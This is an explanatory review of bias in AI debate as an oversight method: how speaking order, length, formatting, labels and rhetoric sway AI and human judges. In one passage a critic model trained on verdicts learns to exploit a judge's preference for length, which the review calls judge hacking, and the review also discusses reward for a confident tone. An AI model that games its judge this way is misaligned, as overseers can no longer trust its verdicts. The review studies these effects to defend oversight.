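# Bias in AI debates: what decides the winner besides the truth, and whether debating models inherit or amplify it

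## What counts as bias in the outcome of an AI debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers are hard for people to check. Two language models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can recognise a correct answer without being able to work it out alone. But the verdict can also depend on who spoke last, who wrote more, or what the judge already believed.

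Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the original rules. Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point they can check, rather than survey everything there is to know about either place.

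The scheme depends on a premise from Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where that holds, honesty is a debater's best strategy. They offered it as an empirical claim, which may be true in some settings and false in others. For it to hold, the opponent has to find the flaw in a false argument, and the judge has to decide the debate on that flaw. Bias can prevent either. A debater may argue weakly for a truth that its training taught it to doubt, and a judge that prefers long answers may read a good refutation and still vote for the longer side.

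In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most later experiments instead assign the false answer to one debater. That debater's win rate measures how often a lie wins once told, but not how often debaters would lie if they could choose their own answers.

### The verdict as a reward

The proposal uses debate to train a model. The model argues both sides, which is called self-play, and learns from which side wins. Once trained, it can answer questions without a debate, so the judge's leanings can affect answers that no judge sees.

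In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model in roughly this way. The model solves a mathematics problem, then attacks the solution as a critic, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards depend only on the vote count, so if the solution's confident tone won some of the six votes, training rewards the tone along with the mathematics. Accordingly, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) include sufficiently reliable human judgement among the assumptions that a safety argument for a debate-trained system would need.

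Researchers usually study what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings, which can teach it to sound right even when it is wrong. Their consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Human experts argued about short stories that the judges could not read, and the judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

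The ten-point gap measures how much adding an opponent helps. It provides little evidence about bias, and consultancy can be a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy could therefore grow without debate getting any better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also asked judges for an answer beforehand. The model Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% correct to 78.9% after reading debates, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after reading consultancies. Its accuracy after debate was about two points higher than after consultancy, but about six points lower than before the debate. Neither gap is statistically firm, but whether debate appears to help or hurt depends on the baseline.

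### Error without bias, and bias without much error

Outcome bias is a systematic shift in who wins, caused by something other than which answer is correct. A judge can be wrong without being biased. If a judge misreads one debate in four at random, the errors favour neither side, and the right answer still wins more often over many debates.

Two judges can be equally accurate even if only one is biased. Suppose each is right in 70% of debates. The first makes mistakes at random, while the second always picks the longer argument, which happens to belong to the correct side 70% of the time. Once debaters learn from the verdicts, the first judge still rewards truth, but the second teaches both sides to write more. The second judge's accuracy then stays at 70% only if the correct side still writes the longer argument that often.

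An experiment in the 2018 paper "AI Safety via Debate" shows that a judge's accuracy and bias can change separately. The judge, a small neural network, had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. When the pixels were picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered across the digits. Irving and colleagues then had an honest debater and a liar choose the pixels in turn, with the liar committed to one false digit from the start. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, a pattern that a liar could use. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The likely cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

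### Where bias gets in

That rule, the speaking order, and the wording of the judge's instructions are all examples of how a debate's design can bias its outcome. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant advantage for the second debater when the two speak in sequence. Irving and colleagues had expected this kind of asymmetry and suggested letting both sides write at the same time, playing every debate twice with the roles exchanged, or giving the disadvantaged side a head start in points, as in Go.

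The judge is the more obvious source of bias. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. The 2018 paper lists this first among its reasons to worry. Model judges can also favor a side because of where or when it appears (position bias), or favor the longer argument regardless of quality (verbosity bias).

The debaters' own beliefs can also bias the outcome. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both debaters are copies of a model that believes something false, the copy defending the falsehood will be more persuasive, even if the judge is neutral.

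The remaining source of bias is training on verdicts, which rewards debaters for finding and exploiting the judge's systematic errors. Researchers call this judge hacking. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's attacks grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem. A word limit stopped this. The sources of bias overlap in this case, because the judge favored length, training produced a critic that exploited that preference, and the original rules allowed it.

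### Inherited, amplified, reduced

A bias in the verdicts was not necessarily caused by the debate. Irving and colleagues sketched the right comparison in 2018, which is to choose a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and see how the bias changes as the debate gets more steps. The baseline is the same judge's answers to the same questions without a debate.

A bias is inherited if it was already present in the judge, or in a debater's training, and appears in the outcome at about its original size. It is amplified if the same judge shows more of it after the debate than before, and reduced if the judge shows less. To determine whether training changed a bias, the trained model is compared with the same model before training. Some effects, such as the advantage of having the last word, exist only in debates, so they count as added biases.

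Overall accuracy can't replace this comparison, because it can stay almost the same while a bias grows. Carro and colleagues gave half of their model judges a true general belief about each topic (grounded judges) and the other half a false one (erroneous judges). With GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate barely changed overall accuracy, from 51.5% to 52.5%. But the grounded judges improved, while the erroneous judges fell from 16.7% correct to 5.6%. The belief influenced verdicts more after the debate than before it, so debate amplified the bias.

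Evidence about AI debate often gets mixed with results from other set-ups because they share the name. Many papers use "multi-agent debate" for a group discussion in which several models exchange answers and try to agree. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) contrasts debate, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, with its own method, in which both agents pursue one goal and benefit together. When a group shares a goal, an error that all its members make may go unchallenged because no one gains by exposing it. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that multi-agent debate made models worse at marking answers right or wrong (87.0% for the best group, against 87.8% for the same model working alone). That finding concerns discussion among judges, so it isn't evidence about two opponents arguing before one judge.

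In a panel, several judges read the same debate and then vote, either immediately or after discussing it. If the verdict shifts during the discussion, the discussion caused the shift. Separating its effect from the debate's requires measuring the verdict after the judges read the debate but before they discuss it.

### The swap test

A simple check for position bias is to show the judge the same material twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this check to models choosing between two chatbot answers. In a hypothetical test on debates, a judge who sees 100 debates in both orders gives 200 verdicts.

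| Result over the two orders | Debates | Verdicts for the right answer | Verdicts for the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 55 | 110 | 55 |
| Wrong both times | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| First speaker wins both times | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Second speaker wins both times | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 118 of 200 (59%) |

Accuracy is 70%. The verdict changed with the speaking order in 30 debates out of 100. The first speaker wins 59% of the time, which is nine points above an even split and on its own suggests only a mild preference.

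The win rate understates this for two reasons. In the 70 debates where the judge stuck to one answer, each side spoke first once, so the first speaker won exactly half of those verdicts, and they drag the average towards 50%. The six debates that went to whoever spoke second also cancel six of the 24 that went to whoever spoke first. If *f* is the share of debates that the first speaker wins in both orders, and *s* the share that the second speaker wins in both, then

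first speaker's win rate = 50% + (*f* − *s*)/2

share of verdicts that depend on order = *f* + *s*

With *f* = 24% and *s* = 6%, these give a first-speaker win rate of 59%, with 30% of verdicts depending on order. If *f* and *s* were both 15%, the first-speaker win rate would be exactly 50%, but 30% of verdicts would still depend on order. *FiRE* (2026), a study of model judges for machine translation, uses "position consistency" for how often the judgement stays the same when the order is swapped, and "position fairness" for how evenly the choices are split between the two positions when both orders are pooled.

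For the debater with the right answer, the gap is 18 points rather than nine. It wins 55 + 24 = 79 debates out of 100 when it speaks first and 55 + 6 = 61 when it speaks second.

The order in which answers are presented can affect real AI judges. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, favoured the first answer in 30% and favoured the second in 5%, though the paired answers were deliberately similar and so hard to separate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order changed between 25.3% and 76.2% of judgements, depending on the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions (59%), which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet when each question was tested separately, position had a significant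 effect on 24 of the 29.

The 30% may overstate how much the verdict depends on order. A model judge may give different verdicts on two identical runs, and a single swap counts that as dependence on order. Noise alone would divide the changed verdicts about evenly between first and second speaker, so a split of 24 to 6 suggests a real preference, but some of the 30 could still be noise. Repeating the same order would show how many. Debates in which the speakers take turns are harder to test, because the second speaker has read the first one's speech. Reversing the roles requires a new debate with new speeches, whereas speeches written simultaneously can be swapped without changing the text.

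Removing the bias doesn't make the judge more accurate either. Tossing a coin for the speaking order would remove either side's built-in advantage, but expected accuracy would stay at 70%. Zheng and colleagues preferred to declare a tie whenever the two orders produced different verdicts, which in this example would leave 55 right verdicts, 15 wrong ones and 30 ties. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) similarly found that when judges pick a score from a list, rotating the list reduced position bias but improved agreement with human raters only where the judge was strongly biased initially.

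The test also can't detect a bias toward a feature of the argument itself, such as its length. A judge who always picks the longer side would pass, and the 15 debates that came out wrong both times may well include such cases. Other biases need different controls. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reversed the order of each debate, capped the length of the arguments, and had rival debaters swap answers when comparing their persuasiveness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave the same rhetorical device to the side with the right answer in some debates and to the side with the wrong answer in others. If they had given it only to the right side, they couldn't have distinguished a judge swayed by the device from one who had found the truth.

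## How do speaking order, length, prompt wording and the choice of model shift an AI judge's verdict?

Some of the earliest evidence on AI judges comes from debates between people. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could pick the winner from transcripts on debate.org, where two users argued for and against a proposition over several rounds and visitors voted on who argued more convincingly. At their best, GPT-3.5 agreed with the visitors in 82.0% of 1,500 debates and GPT-4 in 86.2%. Two of the researchers, who each judged 75 debates, agreed with the visitors in 77.3% and 78.7%. Accuracy here means agreement with the visitors about which side was more convincing, which may not be the side that was right.

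To look for bias, Liu and colleagues drew a balanced sample of about 1,300 debates. The side in favour (Pro) and the side against (Con) each spoke last in half of them, and the last speaker won the visitors' vote in exactly half. If a judge favours one side or the last speaker on this sample, the visitors' votes do not account for it.

### Order

Liu and colleagues kept the transcripts the same and changed only the closing instruction, which asks for the winner's label and lists the two options. They compared a run in which Con's label always came second with a run in which the order was random. With the labels A and B, always putting Con second moved 86 of GPT-3.5's verdicts to Con and 25 to Pro. For GPT-4 the numbers were 54 and 6. Both models favoured the side whose label came second, by a net four to five debates in a hundred. The random run already put Con second half the time, so moving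 Con's label from first to second in every debate would have roughly twice that effect.

Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments themselves in debates between models, which was possible because their debaters write each round simultaneously. The swap affected GPT-3.5-Turbo most, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive as the human judges. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when the swap reversed its verdict, but in a quarter of those cases it remained more than 98% confident, so a judge's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts depend on order.

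Order can matter much more when the question is hard. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Two different models each wrote an argument for one party, and another model decided the case. There was no rebuttal, so the set-up falls between a debate and a comparison of two answers. In the trials that paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 as advocates, they also reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on which model judged.

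Some of those changes are noise. As a check, Suttle and Lillis gave the judges the same cases with no arguments and counted how often each returned its usual answer. This allows a rough estimate of the noise, though it isn't a rerun of the reversed prompts. If a judge gives its usual answer in a share *c* of runs, two runs will disagree at least 1 − *c* of the time and at most 2*c*(1 − *c*) of the time. The minimum applies when the judge answers a few cases at random and the rest the same way every time, and the maximum when it is equally consistent on every case. The last column below shows these limits for five of the 20 judge set-ups.

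| Judge | Winner changed when order was reversed | Wins for the party presented first | Changes to expect from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% | 8–15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 44% | 3–6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 12–21% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 28–40% |

Noise could explain all of Gemini's changes of verdict, but not Claude's or Mistral's. The swap-test formulas imply that Mistral sided both times with whichever party was presented second in about 32% of trials, and with whichever was presented first in only 3%. Magistral's total number of changes could be noise, but most of them also favoured the second party, which noise wouldn't produce. Seven of the 20 set-ups had a statistically significant lean, five of them towards the second party.

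GPT-5-nano's win rate was near even, but its verdicts changed with the speaking order more often than the half expected from coin tosses. Suttle and Lillis suspect that the weakest models can't tell which of two competing arguments is stronger. When GPT-5-nano read only an argument against its own earlier answer, it switched in 82% of trials, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To separate bias from noise, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they altered a cue. For example, if swapping two answers changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 9%, the excess is three percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above five points. Swapping the answers hardly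 changed the verdicts of the five judges that were language models from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did change the verdicts of all eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much, but switching to them to save money may bring position bias back.

The result for the 2026 language models is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two answers, one of which was already known to be better. Appeal judges had disagreed on the legal cases, and order can affect a verdict more when the merits are close. Debate is meant for questions that the judge finds hard, so its order effects may be more like those in the legal cases. The legal study also used older models and a weaker control for noise, so the two results don't contradict each other. Comparisons of answers can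 suggest which cues to test in debates, but they don't reliably predict how large the effects will be.

### The last word

When debaters take turns, nobody answers the final speech. In Liu and colleagues' balanced sample, the visitors gave the last speaker exactly half the wins. GPT-3.5 gave the last speaker 63% to 67% of the wins, depending on the labels, and GPT-4 gave 53% to 55%. GPT-4 also favored the last speaker across 52 transcripts from a series of staged debates.

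The study isolated this effect by selecting debates without editing them, so those that Con closes may differ from those that Pro closes in ways that the balancing missed. Still, the lean appeared with every set of labels and was much stronger in the weaker model.

In the original, unbalanced data, Con spoke last in 78% of debates and won about 60%. In an earlier sample from the same site, always picking the last speaker agreed with the visitors 67.5% of the time, while the open model LLaMA2-70B, which read the debates, agreed with them 65.7% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often by favouring whoever spoke last, and high agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

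Khan and colleagues used simultaneous rounds, so neither side had the last word. But this also means that neither debater can answer the other's final speech, so a false claim made there goes unchallenged.

### Length, formatting and tone

Khan and colleagues encountered verbosity bias while trying to improve their debaters. In one method, a model criticised and rewrote its arguments. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so it was unclear whether they were better. The researchers then had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament over 291 questions. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count.

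Longer arguments may also contain more evidence, so the tournament doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of substance. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated them using 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other that was meant to add no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The expanded answers were nearly three times as long on average. The length-bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

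| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | The same, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

The direction of the length bias differs between model families, though Claude's −0.12 is a net six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers brevity. Its difference from Llama is much clearer. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete. All five judges chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time. They could recognise useful length, but three also rewarded padding. The tests date from spring 2025 and cover only models of that time.

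The legal arguments also suggest that a judge's preference for more text depends on the model. With its smaller reasoning budget, Gemini 3 Pro sided with the advocate who made more separate points in 43% of trials, while Qwen3-8B did so in 59% when allowed to reason. Suttle and Lillis didn't vary the number of points independently, and some advocates tended to make more of them, so the count partly reflects who wrote the argument. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding while its successor favoured the side with fewer points, so it would be unwise to infer a judge's preference from its brand.

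A word limit is the obvious way to reduce the effect of length on the verdict. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100-word arguments and rejected any under 70 or over 150 words. A limit doesn't remove the judge's length bias, but it leaves debaters little room to exploit it. It is also easier to enforce than an instruction to ignore length.

Formatting had a larger effect than padding on most of the judges Soumik tested. He presented the same content once with headings, bullets and bold type, and once as plain prose. On the same scale, the preference for the formatted version ran from +0.40 to +0.76 for four judges and was +0.10 for GPT-4o. He also reversed the positions of the two versions, so their order can't explain the preference. In a subset of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges were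 comparing answers rather than debates, but a debate can avoid the problem by requiring plain text from both sides.

Tone affected the typed decision models most. When Lukassen and colleagues had the better answer rewritten in an emotional tone, such as an angry or fearful one, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, but one was clearer, so the drop means that tone outweighed the difference in clarity, not that the judges accepted false answers.

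### Labels and instructions

The labels given to the debaters can change an AI judge's verdict. Liu and colleagues tried A and B, P and C, 1 and −1, and Pro and Con, then swapped each pair between the two sides without changing the arguments. With 1 and −1, the swap changed 589 of GPT-3.5's roughly 1,300 verdicts, or about 45%. In 556 of those, the side labelled −1 won both times. With A and B, 237 verdicts changed, mostly in favour of B. GPT-4's verdicts changed less often, 177 times with 1 and −1 and 40 times with A and B.

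The letters M and N, which are neighbours in the alphabet but rarely mark a first and a second option, produced minimal bias in GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from how people normally use labels. Neutral labels are therefore an easy and effective remedy. Assigning A and B at random is weaker, because it balances the bias over many debates but the label can still change the verdict in any single debate.

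Accuracy is a poor way to choose labels. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors most often when the sides were labelled 1 and −1, even though it leaned towards −1. In the sample used to measure accuracy, Con had the label −1 and won about 60% of debates, so the lean may have raised accuracy. The same lean would have lowered accuracy if Pro had usually won.

In the balanced sample, GPT-3.5 leaned towards Pro and GPT-4 towards Con even when the labels and their order were assigned at random. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from the arguments, the models' views on the topics or a general tendency to agree or disagree with a proposition.

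Small changes in the question can matter just as much. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 for the loser instead of the winner, its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 37.7%. If it had ignored the change and always kept naming the winner, it would have scored 18%, so it probably did that in many debates. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 80.9%.

More elaborate instructions don't reliably improve a judge's verdicts. Soumik had judges score two answers on five criteria, including accuracy and clarity, before choosing between them. On a set of deliberately misleading items, this lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%, left Claude's at 74.0% and raised Gemini Flash's from 80.0% to 82.0%. Lukassen and colleagues told all their judges to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Several typed decision models still favored an answer when it was attributed to a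 famous model.

### Unverified quotations

In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, the judge can't read the story under discussion, so the debaters' quotations from it are the main evidence. A program checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and the judge is prompted to trust only the verified ones. The model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations anyway, which the researchers class as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what someone tells them.

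They also had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that consisted only of quotations, only of arguments, or of both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters can lie more easily in their own words.

This comparison measures the value of checkable evidence, not how far one invented quotation moves a verdict. Testing that would mean adding a false quotation to an otherwise fixed speech, with and without the warning mark. In any case, the program could delete unverified quotations before the judge sees them, a simple safeguard that wouldn't depend on the judge following instructions.

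### Judges and debaters built on the same model

A judge may prefer text written by its own model, which researchers call self-preference. This can bias the verdict when different models debate each other, but not when both debaters are copies of one model, because the preference then applies equally to both.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters built on four language models. Changing the judge altered the ranking of some debaters, but they saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly. This evidence comes directly from debates, but it is limited because they didn't design the tournament to measure self-preference, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

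Tests of whether judges favor models from their own family are hard to interpret because models differ in skill. If a GPT judge prefers a GPT advocate, that may be because the advocate is better. In the legal cases, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Those results suggest that judges don't simply favor their own family, since the judges, including OpenAI's own models, consistently found OpenAI's GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate. Soumik likewise found that preferences between answers by Gemini and Claude didn't consistently follow the judge's family, but the answers may have differed in quality.

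*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of 15 people per speech. Each speech was rated on its own, so speaking order could not bias the judge. The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human rating.

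Strictness does no harm in a debate if it lowers both sides' scores equally, but a judge that is stricter with one kind of writing can change the winner when the debaters write differently, as a person and a model might. Five strong judges all rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human experts, so they aren't generally stricter with machine writing. Self-preference alone can't explain those ratings, because only two of the judges came from OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.1, and the others were Claude, Qwen and Llama models.

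### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to declare a tie when the judge picks different winners in the two orders. Soumik tested this on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly right and the other has some superficial appeal, and found that accuracy fell for all five judges.

| Judge | One order | Both orders, tie if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
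| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Ties are the cause, because every LLMBar item has a right answer and a tie therefore always counts as an error. When a judge picks the right answer in only one order, the rule records a tie, which discards the right verdict and never corrects the wrong one.

On MT-Bench, a tie could be the correct verdict, since people had marked 97 of 400 answer pairs as ties. There, the same rule raised agreement with people's verdicts by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

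The losses also show a dependence on order that did not appear when Soumik gave the same judges two identical answers. Their net preference for the first or the second was at most 0.04, but that test can miss order effects because a judge can call identical answers a tie and preferences in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points on LLMBar suggests that at least one verdict in nine was right only in the original order. Some of that may be noise, because the same order was not repeated.

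Debate needs a winner, so ties are a poor fit. In training, each debater could receive half the reward when the two verdicts differ. That would be fair to both sides, but the debater arguing for the wrong answer would still get half the reward when the judge couldn't decide on the merits. A person could review those debates instead.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking the judge to reason first, which should direct its attention to the arguments, may introduce a new bias. In a small pilot by Liu and colleagues, doing this seemed to reduce GPT-3.5's lean towards the label listed second, in this case Con. But the verdicts moved further towards Pro than they did when the researchers removed the order effect by shuffling. It is more likely that reasoning added a bias towards Pro that offset the existing lean towards Con. In that case, the two biases would have added up if Pro's label had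 come second.

Reasoning can also make a judge more biased even as its measured accuracy rises. In Soumik's tests, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0% and reduced its preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49. But GPT-4o's preference for padded answers went from almost nothing to +0.26, while its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.4%, a change too small to be statistically reliable. Debaters could exploit that preference in a debate without a word limit, even if the judge did well on other tests.

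For single debate speeches, Sternlicht and colleagues found that reasoning brought most larger models slightly closer to human rankings but made some smaller ones worse. In the legal cases, reasoning had no consistent effect on how much order mattered. When the order was reversed, GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its verdicts with less reasoning and 31% with more, while Qwen3-32B changed 20% without reasoning and 26% with it.

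## Are human judges swayed by the same devices?

Irving and colleagues designed debate with human judges in mind. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked whether people can judge debates well enough. A biased judge who drops the bias once an opponent exposes it could still give unbiased verdicts. But a judge who accepts anything that confirms a bias would reward debaters for appealing to it, which could make the debates more biased than the judge. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they called this only an intuition. The range between failure and success could be wide, the threshold could vary by question, and they didn't know whether people are above it.

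The models of 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so researchers proposed experiments with people as the two debaters and the judge. The experimenters would need to know the right answer, the wrong answer would have to be plausible, and the judge would need some facts to check. The debaters would also have to be skilled, because a person who lies badly loses for reasons that wouldn't apply to a trained AI, and the experiment would then make debate look safer than it is.

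Irving and Askell also wanted debates on subjects where people have a known bias. One of their ideas built on a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that the chance of a reply depended on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Adding a few steps of debate about each candidate could show whether argument weakens or strengthens that bias.

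### Sixty-eight detective debates

In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University reported an experiment that tested more directly how susceptible people are to rhetoric. They filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Two models argued over each of four short detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, one side accuses a guest whose pointed heels dent the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel with large pockets. Each side retold the facts, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal.

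Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four rhetorical devices. Each device had two versions for the right side and two for the wrong side, which made 16 manipulated debates per story and 68 debates in all, including the plain ones.

They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate without seeing the story and was paid $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict.

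| Device | What the speaker did | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Measured all later evidence against one early point | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relied on a fallacy, such as a straw man or false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
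| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant (p = .002), but none of the four devices had a significant effect on its own. The four estimates are also too imprecise to rank. Each is based on about 75 judges, and reliably detecting an 8.6-point shift for one device would take roughly 250.

The verbosity result should be read differently from the rest because the longer speech also contained a second argument, which can be a good reason to change one's mind. Soumik's padded answers, by contrast, were meant to add no new facts, and some AI judges preferred them anyway. One judge of a manipulated *Diamond Necklace* debate sided with the colonel's accuser because the big pockets seemed a better clue than the dents. In the researchers' plan for that story, the pockets are the second reason, which the plain accusation leaves out. That judge may have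 responded to the extra argument rather than to the extra words. The other three devices average 7.8 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on verbosity.

The reading-speed limit that removed 29 of the 31 excluded people wasn't in the preregistered plan. Analyzing all 400 people would show whether the limit affected the results.

### What 8.6 points means

The Brown researchers estimated the pooled shift with a logistic regression:

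logit P(*Y* = 1) = *α* + *βX*

*Y* is 1 if the judge picks Side A, which always speaks first, and 0 if the judge picks Side B. *X* is 1 if Side A uses the device, −1 if Side B does and 0 if nobody does. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *α* is the log-odds of a vote for Side A when neither side uses the device, and *β* is how much the device adds to its user's log-odds of being picked.

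To express the effect in percentage points, the researchers took half the difference between Side A's predicted win rate when it uses the device and when its opponent does:

Δ = ½ [*σ*(*α* + *β*) − *σ*(*α* − *β*)], where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

In an evenly balanced debate *α* is zero, and Δ reduces to *σ*(*β*) − ½. A shift of 8.6 points then gives the side using the device a win rate of 58.6%, so *β* = ln(0.586/0.414), or about 0.35. The device turns even odds into odds of about 1.4 to 1. Moving it from one side to the other raises the second side's win rate by 17.2 points, from 41.4% to 58.6%.

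The same *β* matters less in a lopsided debate. If one side would win 90% of the time without any device, a *β* of 0.35 raises that to about 93% when the favourite uses the device and lowers it to about 86% when the underdog does. This follows from the shape of the model, but the experiment didn't test it.

The fitted values were *α* = 0.448 and *β* = 0.366. They describe the two manipulated conditions better than the plain debates.

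| Who used a device | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The first speaker did no better with a device than without one. The whole shift comes from debates in which the second speaker used the device and won about as often as the first. The model can't represent this, because in it a device adds the same amount to either side's log-odds. With only 72 judges, the 70.8% could easily be ten points off, so the asymmetry may be chance. Either way, the 8.6 points come from comparing a device on one side with a device on the other, so they aren't evidence that any speaker gains 8.6 points by adding one to a plain speech.

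Just over 51% of judges were right in both the plain and the manipulated debates. Devices that help the right side as often as the wrong one change individual verdicts but not average accuracy.

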